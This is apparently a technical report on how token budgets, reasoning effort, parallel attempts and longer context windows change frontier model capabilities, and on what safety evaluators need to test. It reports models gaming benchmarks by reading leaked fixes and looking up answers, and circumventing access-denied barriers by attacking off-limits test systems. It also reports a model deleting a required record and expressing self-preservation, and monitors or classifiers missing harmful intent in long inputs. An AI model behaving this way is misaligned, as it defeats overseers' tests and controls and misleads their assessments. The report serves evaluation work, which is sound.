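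AISI's data partly support this. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would take, although individual tasks varied a lot. AISI's original tests on The Last Ones also cost far less than an expert would charge. McFadyen and colleagues list a spending limit of about $80 per run, which is $4 an hour when spread over 20 hours of expert work.

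The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, replied to Greenblatt by pointing to curves from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. Ord noted that at low budgets some models' horizons grow much faster than their spending, before returns fall off at high budgets. Greenblatt answered that the METR curves come from cutting runs off early, like the replayed Cybench attempts in *Beyond Success Rate*, so they don't show the best a model could do for a given cost.

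AISI's capability curves have the same weakness, which matters to a developer here because a curve drawn from long runs may understate what the model could do under the old token cap and so exaggerate the gain from raising it. To measure the change, evaluators should run the model once with the old cap enforced and once with the new one.

Greenblatt's distinction bears on whether AI progress is affordable and can continue, but a safety assessment is still necessary. If a model could carry out a two-hour attack under the old cap and a ten-hour one under the new cap, users can do more harm than before, even if the number of tokens is reasonable. The distinction helps an assessor predict where the gain will appear. If the extra budget mainly lets the model finish longer tasks, a test made up of short tasks will miss most of the gain.

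### Effort levels on the same weights

McFadyen and colleagues kept effort high throughout, so their curves show the effect of letting a model work for longer at that setting, but they can't show what users would gain from a new effort level.

Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at each effort level on an index that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, compiles from several tests. Digital Applied (2026) reports results from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 system card on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of difficult, realistic programming tasks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a much easier task, choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares effort levels on eight models across four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and scaffold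 the same.

| Model | Test | Lower effort | Higher effort | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Artificial Analysis index | 51 at low | 61 at max | Dubach |
| Claude Fable 5 | FrontierCode Diamond | About 11.5% at low | 30.9% at max | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.5 | FrontierCode Diamond | 5–6% | 5–6% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5 Nano | Word meanings | 77.0% at lowest | 84.3% at highest | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |
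| GPT-5.5 | Word meanings | 95.0% at low | 95.6% at xhigh | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |
| Grok 4.3 | Word meanings | 93.1% at low | 92.9% at high | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76 of 89 at high | 73 of 89 at xhigh | Sun and colleagues |

Reasoning effort makes the most difference when a task is hard for the model but within its ability. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on word meanings, and it didn't score above about 6% on the FrontierCode Diamond programming tasks at any effort level. Fable 5 almost tripled its score on the same tasks with more effort. An assessor therefore can't assume that a gain measured on one model applies to another, or use an easy benchmark to show that a new effort level is harmless.

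The gains also continue above "high" effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 on the index at high, 59 at xhigh and 61 at max, while the cost per task rose from $0.43 to $0.95. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra at max and xhigh effort, but at high effort it ranks below Astra at max. Which of two models ranks higher can therefore depend on the effort levels the evaluators choose.

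GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score on Terminal-Bench at xhigh effort isn't good evidence that the model gets worse. At xhigh, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved, a difference that chance could easily produce. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per level. On another benchmark, which they ran four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. To detect a small change between effort levels, evaluators need several runs of every task at each level.

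Higher effort can also raise scores without reflecting greater ability. On SWE-Bench Pro, the original test environment contains the project's history, which can include the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. The same leak could have raised AISI's SWE-Bench Pro scores if its environments kept the history. Evaluators comparing effort levels should read a sample of transcripts to see how the model succeeded, because a higher score may come from more cheating.

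An effort label is also a poor measure of total compute. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

Users can also switch between reasoning levels. Sun and colleagues tested starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest if a check shows that the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% at the highest level alone to 88.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 76.1% to 83.0%. Part of that gain comes from having a second attempt. Still, someone who can check the result, as an attacker usually can, might do better by mixing levels than a system card's results for any single level would suggest.

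### When longer reasoning makes results worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In one task, the model has to count two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were numerical and to about 80% when they were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractions.

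The Opus 4 result is stronger evidence than the DeepSeek R1 result that longer reasoning can lower accuracy. Opus 4's accuracy fell when the researchers asked it for more reasoning, which is close to what a developer does by raising an effort setting. For DeepSeek R1, they sampled five answers to each question without asking for a particular length, ranked them from shortest to longest, and found that accuracy fell as length increased. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so this doesn't show that forcing the model to think longer would cause the same drop.

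When predicting grades, more reasoning also led models to shift from sensible assumptions to plausible but misleading clues, although a few worked examples largely corrected this. The researchers designed their tasks to provoke such failures and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests. They used models from 2025, so the size of the drops may be different for current ones.

Recent models still don't always do best at their highest setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first stated that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, but Anthropic corrected this to high effort two days later. Sun and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project. It passed at a lower effort level. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but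 also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the test required.

AISI's finding that larger budgets help on many hard tasks still holds. But a cumulative capability curve can't go down, so it can't show when a setting makes results worse. Evaluators can find such settings by testing several effort levels separately and scoring the model's final answer.

### Refusals and resistance to misuse

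Longer reasoning can also change whether a model agrees to do something harmful. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow specific safety rules and resist attempts to get around them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) supports this with tests of 15 models on harmful requests broken into fragments, where the aim becomes clear only when the model combines them. The models were highly safe when a request was explicit but much less safe when they had to infer it. More reasoning effort improved refusals, but some answers were still unsafe.

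A model that refuses harmful requests may still ignore restrictions while carrying out a legitimate task. In one OpenAI test, models at maximum effort ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. On hacking problems chosen to be extremely hard or impossible, Sol attacked off-limits parts of the test system 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards. The comparison shows that a newer model can behave much better at maximum effort, but it doesn't isolate the effect of effort because the two models have different weights.

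In a more direct comparison, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. They used the version of SWE-Bench Pro with restricted internet access, which blocked the attempts. Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation in its answers to questions when it reasoned for longer. The evidence from Sol's actions matters more for agents, because a model's written answers may not predict what it would do.

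A developer that raises a model's reasoning effort needs to repeat its tests of refusals and of behavior during long tasks, because the earlier results may not hold at the new level. A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily make the model safer, since the harmful answers it still gives may be more useful. For example, if higher effort cuts unsafe answers from 4% to 2% of harmful requests but raises the share of those answers that would work from 10% to 30%, then working harmful answers increase from 0.4% to 0.6% of harmful requests.

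## Measuring the effect of parallel attempts

A developer can also spend extra compute on several attempts instead of one longer attempt. For example, a new mode might run a model sixteen times on the same request and return one answer. How much this helps depends on coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) and selection (the system's ability to identify a right attempt).

### How systems combine attempts

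The simplest method is to run the model several times on the same task, each time from a fresh start, and count a success if any attempt works. For example, if the task is to find an input that crashes a program, test software can run the program on the input from each attempt and record which ones crash it.

A majority vote doesn't need a checker. The software collects the final answer from every attempt and returns the most common one. If seven of sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem end in 42 and every other answer appears less often, the software returns 42. Voting works for short answers that match exactly, but not for laboratory plans that differ from one attempt to the next. It also discards a correct answer that only one attempt found.

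A scoring model can compare longer answers. It rates each attempt, and the software returns the highest-rated one. The scorer can be a separately trained model, like the one that ranked o1's thousand answers on the AIME, or the original model prompted to act as a judge.

Copies of a model working in parallel can also share notes on what they tried and how well it worked, so the others can avoid approaches that failed or build on partial successes. Their attempts are then no longer independent, so the usual formula for pass@k doesn't apply.

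### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2%, pass@16 is about 28% and pass@100 is about 87%. A test with one attempt per task would make this ability look almost absent, although a user who made a hundred attempts would usually succeed at least once.

The formula describes one task, but evaluators usually report an average over many. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for the model and it has a 4% chance on each of the others. The average is still 2%, but with 100 attempts the model solves about 98% of the possible tasks, so pass@100 is about 49%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that putting the average into the formula gives an upper bound on pass@k, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

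When tasks differ in difficulty, later gains also take more attempts. If p is 2% on every task, every 34 or so additional attempts halve the share of unsolved tasks. If many tasks are very hard, each halving can require several times as many attempts as the last. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more compute.

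To estimate pass@k, evaluators run the model n times on a task and count c successes. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%. That shortcut is too low on average when p comes from only a few runs.

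The estimate works only when k is no larger than n. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per task can't determine pass@k for a larger k without assumptions about task difficulty, however many tasks the benchmark contains. In the example above, pass@5 is 9.6% if every task has a 2% success rate and 9.2% if half the tasks are impossible. Five runs per task would barely distinguish the two cases, yet pass@100 is 87% in the first and 49% in the second.

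A developer that ran each task five times therefore can't predict precisely how a mode with 100 attempts will perform. It can still use the simple formula as an upper limit if it knows the average success rate well enough. But a score of zero on single attempts is weak evidence about such a mode, because a model that fails in all of 300 independent runs could still have a true success rate of about 1%, which would allow a pass@100 of up to 63%.

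In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts, so repetition doesn't help if a model has practically no chance on each attempt.

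### Finding the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The final success rate is coverage multiplied by the chance that the system picks a correct answer when there is one. If coverage is 87% and the system picks a correct answer for 60% of those problems, the final success rate is about 52%.

In Brown and colleagues' mathematics tests, increasing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the answers chosen by voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The selection methods couldn't find the rare right answers that the extra attempts produced.

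More recent models have the same problem, though a good checker almost removes it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost reasoning models on 100 programming problems each. Every model wrote three programs per problem, and the study compared several ways of choosing among them.

| Method | Right answers out of 500 |
|---|---|
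| One separate attempt, with no selection | 419 |
| The same model judges three programs | 376 |
| The same judge, but the system keeps the first program if the judge gives no usable answer | 437 |
| The system picks the program that passes the most example tests | 453 |
| Perfect selection | 457 |

The judge did worse than a single attempt mostly because it often failed to return a usable choice. The models had written a correct program for 457 problems, but the judge scored only 376. A small software repair recovered 61 of the lost answers. An evaluator who saw only the judge's score might wrongly conclude that parallel attempts made the models weaker.

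The mathematics problems came with no example tests. Judging with the same repair gave 186 right answers and voting gave 182, a difference that could be due to chance. One model, Qwen3-Next, produced a right answer to 38 of the 60 problems, but the judge chose a wrong answer for eight of those. That left 30 problems solved, compared with 31 from a single attempt.

Choosing the best attempt is also difficult for agents. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. Going from one attempt to four raised coverage by about 50% on average. Voting, comparing attempts in pairs and having the model judge its own work all fell short of that coverage, and some results got worse with more attempts. GPT-5 generally judged other models' attempts less accurately than those models judged their own.

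These results explain why code and exploits gain more from parallel attempts than open-ended advice does. An attacker can test every exploit, and so will almost always find a working one if the attempts include one. A novice with sixteen plans for growing a pathogen would need time and materials to try each one, while an expert could rule out many bad plans by reading them. Evaluators therefore have to decide who would choose among the attempts before estimating how much a parallel mode would help.

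Even an automatic check can accept wrong answers. Suppose 2% of attempts are right and another 1% are wrong but pass the tests. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the accepted answer will be right only two times in three, and allowing more attempts can't change that. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that weaker models produced more of these false successes on two sets of simple programming tasks. With a penalty for each false success, the best number of attempts was often below ten. An attacker loses little if the false success is an exploit that fails, but could lose months if it is a bad laboratory plan.

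Hacking tests can also overstate the benefit of parallel attempts because each attempt usually gets a fresh copy of the target. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or change the system. An attacker who can copy the target's software and practise on it in private avoids much of this problem. Pass@k on fresh copies is a reasonable estimate of that attacker's chance of success, but it is too high for an attacker who has to learn on the live network.

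### One long attempt or several short ones

With a fixed token budget, more attempts mean less work on each. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined this tradeoff using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics. The model did best on easier questions when it spent the whole budget revising a single attempt, and on harder ones when it mixed revisions with fresh starts. No method helped much on the hardest questions. Matching the method to the difficulty gave about the same accuracy as plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. The researchers had trained special versions of the model to revise and score answers, so these results don't show what a change of settings alone would achieve.

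In a more recent AISI study of unchanged models, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use a benchmark's whole token cap with ten runs that each got a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Any of ten short runs | Gain in points | Total tokens at which ten runs began to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | About 23,000 |
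| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

Parallel attempts helped most on question answering and least on tasks with a persistent environment, where changes to files and other state carry over from one step to the next. A model fixing a large software project has to read the code, find the fault and test a repair. Ten short attempts repeat the reading ten times, and each may run out of tokens before the repair works. A question from Humanity's Last Exam needs less preparation, so starting over uses few extra tokens.

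However, these gains are in coverage only. They are largest on the question-answering benchmarks, where a user would have the most trouble recognising the best answer. A product without a good selector would gain less than the table shows.

Grading errors also matter more with ten attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. On Humanity's Last Exam, a check against two stronger models found that the automatic grader had wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gain. The HealthBench result is less certain, because a run passed if its score was above roughly the median, and the grader's scores were noisy. Pass@10 needs only one passing score, so errors that raise scores affect it more than errors that lower them, and some of the 28-point gain may be noise. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because scores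 were about as often too low as too high, but that is true of an average, not of pass@10.

Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems. An assessor can't assume that the best split for one model will suit its successor. The comparison left out AISI's two cyber benchmarks, so it doesn't show how an attacker should divide a budget.

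*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) looks for the best way to divide a fixed budget between longer sessions and more sessions. It measures how much an agent's work improves with each additional token and starts a new session when the improvement slows. For a safety test, evaluators can simply try a few splits on the dangerous tasks and report the strongest result.

### Attempts that share notes

Independent attempts waste some of their compute repeating one another's mistakes. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they share what they learn. The agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, to attempt 12 long tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, formalising a mathematical proof and developing a browser exploit. They worked for 12 hours and could check their scores as they went. In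 the team version, ten agents posted notes on a shared forum, with no manager and no assigned roles.

Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on the four tasks where the researchers tested one. Agents tended to copy a teammate's best solution, which helped small teams but could leave a large one pursuing a single idea.

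The researchers explain the result with a formula for the best of several scores. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent samples is

μ + a_N σ,

where a_N is about 1.5 for ten samples and 2.5 for 100. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula predicts about 82 for the best of 100. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives about 92 for the best of ten. Using teams meant ten times fewer samples, but the higher average more than made up for it. The formula correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, and did worse where scores were far from a bell curve.

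The browser task is the most relevant to safety. On a scale from 0 to 16, single agents averaged 3.75 and teams averaged 5.40. The best of ten teams scored 16.7% higher than the best of 100 independent agents. Wang and colleagues warn that capability tests on single agents may understate what teams can do. The result comes from only one exploit task and about ten team runs, but it shows that pass@k from separate runs isn't an upper limit on what agents can achieve when they communicate.

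Teams can also narrow the performance gap between a cheap model and an expensive one. The Qwen teams outscored five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks at the same cost. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can build such a team, so the model's first assessment should include a team.

How a team is organised also affects its performance. When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than independent agents on all three tasks compared. A developer launching a team mode should test that mode itself, because results from a differently organised team could overstate or understate its performance.

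### What to report

Evaluators should report the number of attempts k, the selection method, the total tokens, and both pass@1 and pass@k. The token total should include discarded attempts and any tokens used for judging. If a model makes ten attempts of 2 million tokens each, it uses 20 million tokens before selection begins, so comparing those attempts with a single 2-million-token run would mix the effect of parallel work with the effect of using more tokens.

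Pass@1 measures how often a single ordinary attempt succeeds, and pass@k measures how often someone with a perfect checker could find a success among k attempts, so neither can replace the other. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k, and recommends reporting results at several values of k from 1 to 256. A model that looks weaker on single attempts may therefore be more useful to an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

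If a mode returns only one answer, evaluators should also report the success rate after selection. Yang and colleagues recommend recording what happened at each selection stage, so that readers can tell whether the judge made a wrong choice or returned nothing. Evaluators should also state whether attempts shared notes and whether each started with a fresh copy of the environment.

For the invented model with a 2% success rate on every task, a complete entry might read: "16 independent attempts on fresh copies; a model judge chose one answer; 33 million tokens per task, including 1 million for judging; pass@1 2%, pass@16 28%, success after selection 17%." A reader assessing hacking would look mainly at the 28%, since an attacker can check every attempt. For advice that users can't check, the 17% is closer to the success rate they would get from the product.

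## Testing a longer context window

A larger token budget lets a model work for longer, while a longer context window lets it consult more text at once. Suppose a company's software is 700,000 tokens long, and a function in one file is safe only if another file checks the user's input first. With a 200,000-token window, a model looking for flaws has to read the software in pieces and may never see both files together. With a million-token window, it can compare them directly.

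### How a window can grow

Some models can accept much longer inputs than their developers allow. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, quotes Anthropic's March 2024 announcement of the Claude 3 models. Anthropic set their window at 200,000 tokens but said all three could accept more than a million. Raising such a limit doesn't change the weights, so the developer can test the full length before the first release, long before most users get it.

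Other models need a change in how they track the position of each token. Most open-weight models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). The model calculates how much an earlier token should count by comparing that token's list of numbers with the current token's list. RoPE first rotates each list by angles that grow with the token's position, so the comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens. If that distance is longer than any in training, the model was not trained on some of the resulting angles, and its accuracy drops.

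Position interpolation shrinks RoPE's rotation angles to fit the range used in training. For two tokens a distance Δ apart, it replaces the usual angle ωΔ with ωΔ/s, where s is the new context length divided by the old one. Going from 256,000 tokens to about a million makes s equal to 4, so a distance of 800,000 tokens produces the angle that 200,000 tokens produced in training. But the angle between neighbouring tokens also becomes four times smaller, which can make their order harder to distinguish.

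A later method, YaRN, reduces this problem by scaling fast and slow rotations differently. It multiplies each ω by (1 − κ)/s + κ. For the fastest rotations, which mostly track nearby word order, κ is close to 1, so they change little. For the slowest, κ is close to 0, so their angles shrink by almost the full factor of s.

In *Jet-Long*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead keep exact positions for nearby tokens and make distant ones share position numbers. At four times the original length, each group of four distant tokens gets one number. They tested Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model with a 256,000-token window, on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that involve finding and tracking information. The model scored 74.7% at its original length. At a million tokens, with the same weights, it scored 26.8% without adjustment, 57.7% with YaRN and 64.0% with Jet-Long.

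Rescaling without training doesn't always work well. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) found that using YaRN this way had much the same effect as cutting the input to the original length. The model still wrote fluently but missed information far back in the text. YaRN also lowered Qwen3-30B's score at its original length from 74.7% to 62.2%. Developers therefore have to test a rescaled model at both its original and extended lengths.

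Many developers combine rescaling with further training, which changes the weights. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes LLaMA models that reached 32,000 tokens through position interpolation and a small amount of fine-tuning. Gelberg and colleagues' method removes the position signals and then briefly retrains the model.

Compaction and external memory let a model continue a task past its context limit without a larger window. With external memory, the scaffold lets a model save notes to a file and read them back later. Neither technique requires new weights, but a developer may train a model to use compaction well, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

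| Method | What changes | Are the weights the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a serving limit | The longest input the service accepts | Yes |
| Rescaling positions | The formula for the rotations | Yes, unless the developer also fine-tunes the model |
| Removing position signals | The model's design, followed by brief retraining | No |
| Compaction or external memory | The scaffold | Yes, unless the developer trains the model to use it |

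Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can apply any of the training-free methods in the table, so the model's first assessment should include a test with a rescaled context window.

### What a longer window could add

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) lists three uses for the longer window: reading over 75,000 lines of code in one request, combining dozens of research papers, and running agents through hundreds of tool calls. Each could also be misused. An attacker could search stolen source code for flaws that span many files, someone trying to make a weapon could combine scattered findings about a pathogen, and an agent could keep track of more machines during a break-in.

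The best evidence comes from long agent runs that used compaction rather than a larger window. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that hacking involves trying many paths and running commands whose long logs quickly fill the window. OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows per task. The model passed two simulated attacks that GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1 had all failed, and OpenAI lists its improved ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes. However, the model also had new weights, so these results can't show how much compaction contributed.

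Outside testers found little or no improvement. Irregular, which did not make full use of compaction, judged the model's hacking ability similar to GPT-5's or slightly lower. That fits OpenAI's explanation, although the two companies used different tasks. METR found that the model did not do significantly better with a compaction scaffold than with METR's usual one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, turned compaction on and reran every task setup in which at least one run had passed 100,000 tokens. Scores rose slightly overall, but some fell. METR and Apollo kept the weights the same, so their comparisons are better evidence about the setting than OpenAI's comparison between models, but neither measured hacking.

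If a product already uses compaction, a longer window mainly replaces summaries with the original text. Anthropic quotes customers who had lost details to compaction while debugging, or who had split large code changes into pieces and missed connections between files. Testimonials chosen by a company are weak evidence of how large the gain is, but they suggest which tasks an evaluator should use to look for it.

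### Usable length and nominal length

A model's nominal context length is the most text it will accept, and its usable length is how much it can work with reliably. Nominal lengths are still growing. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of 4 million tokens on 2 December. The company reports 92.6% on RULER at that length but only 68% on LongBench v2, which requires more reasoning over long documents.

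*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured how agents' performance changes as the amount of material they have to read grows. It used 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. Each task had versions with the same instructions but between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens of material. Each length had 75 test cases, and a script checked whether the agent had completed the task correctly.

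| Model | Window | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

The Gemini result is the clearest sign of a gap between nominal and usable length, because the material filled at most about a quarter of the window. Opus 4.5 could not hold all 256,000 tokens, so its last score partly reflects lost text. Longer versions of the task also contained more items to process, which makes it harder even for a model with perfect recall. Past 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising for most models, although there was more to read. Compaction, memory tools and similar techniques raised success rates substantially, and generally helped the stronger models more.

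*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separates the effect of length from that of workload by inserting unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell even when the models could retrieve all the evidence, but the experiment used two small, older models. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports tests of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The strongest models did well on several basic tasks, but every model's scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder.

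Results at a moderate length may not predict results at the full window. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points on questions about documents as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 had the smallest drop of any model at 128,000 tokens, 3.2 points, but had lost 29.3 points at 200,000.

A longer context window matters for safety if it lets the model do something it couldn't do under the old limit, even if the model does it less reliably than a short task. A developer who compares long tasks only with short ones could therefore underestimate the added danger. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has an 8,000-token window, scored 0% on RULER at 64,000 tokens and about 58% after rescaling. An attacker can also make up for low reliability by trying repeatedly.

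### A test for the longer window

Evaluators can begin by running the same dangerous tasks at the old and new limits, with the same weights, effort level and tools. Some tasks should fit easily inside the old window. Raising the serving limit shouldn't affect scores on those tasks, but rescaling might. Other tasks should be long enough to trigger compaction under the old limit, to show what the model gains from keeping the full text.

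If the token budget counts the whole context again at every call, a budget of 10 million tokens allows 80 calls with 125,000 tokens of context but only 12 with 800,000. The longer window could then look worse simply because the model ran out of tokens. But one customer that Anthropic quotes raised its agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Evaluators should run one comparison with equal budgets and another with the largest budget that each product allows.

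The most informative tasks have evidence that doesn't fit inside the old window. Evaluators could follow the LOCA-bench design and build versions of a software project that range from 100,000 to 900,000 tokens and contain the same flaw. Finding the flaw should require facts from files further apart than the old limit. The relevant files should appear at the beginning, middle and end in different versions, because models tend to use evidence in the middle least. *General Decision Models* (2026) found this pattern in three models on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

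At the old limit, the model should still have compaction and a search tool. An agent that can search for a function's name may find the files it needs without reading the whole project, so a test without search would exaggerate what the longer window adds. The model should run at both its default and highest effort levels. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their input, more models benefited significantly from extra reasoning when the input was long.

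*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that long inputs can weaken a model's refusals, so evaluators should repeat the refusal tests at the full new length. They should also check that input classifiers and monitors cover everything the model reads. A classifier with a 200,000-token window would have to process a million-token request in at least five parts, and it could miss a harmful purpose that is clear only when the parts are read together. A longer window can also help monitoring by reducing the need for compaction.

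### What developers published

On 12 August 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum context window of Claude Sonnet 4, a model already in use, from 200,000 tokens to a million. The longer window was at first in public beta for API customers with high or custom rate limits. Three later changes widened access to a long window or raised the default length.

| Date | Change | What the announcement covers | New safety test mentioned |
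|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4's maximum rises from 200,000 to 1 million tokens | Uses, prices, customers' comments | None |
| March 2026 | The million-token window on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 leaves beta | Prices, a recall score, customers' comments | None |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT accounts can use a million-token window with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Instructions, performance, cost | None |
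| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol's default in Codex and Work rises from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens | Fewer compactions, usage charges | None |

The companies may have tested the longer window without publishing the results, or their original assessments may already have covered it. The March 2026 announcement does include a capability result, a score of 78.3% for Opus 4.6 on MRCR v2, which tests recall in long conversations. The score indicates that the model can find details across a million tokens, but MRCR v2 doesn't test dangerous tasks or safeguards.

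GPT-5.6 Sol already had a documented context window of 1,050,000 tokens. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who posts as Tibo, explained how to turn on the longer window in Codex and said that OpenAI had tuned the default for performance and cost. According to the newsletter Trilogy AI, the million-token setting had worked only for people with API keys until OpenAI made a change on its servers. Many more people then had access to the longer window, though its maximum size didn't change.

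The October change affected only GPT-6.1 Sol's default context window, since users could already choose up to a million tokens. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the new default as well tested, but also as a balance between user experience and performance.

Companies that build products on these models also set context limits. Kiro's *Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 upgraded to 1M context window* announces that the coding tool's limit for both models has risen from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, and likewise mentions no safety test. Anthropic had already released the same weights with a million-token option. Whether Anthropic's first assessment covers Kiro's longer window depends on the length it tested. If a developer states that length in its system card, readers can check whether the assessment covers the window in any product built on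 the model.

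## Testing changes in sampling and numerical precision

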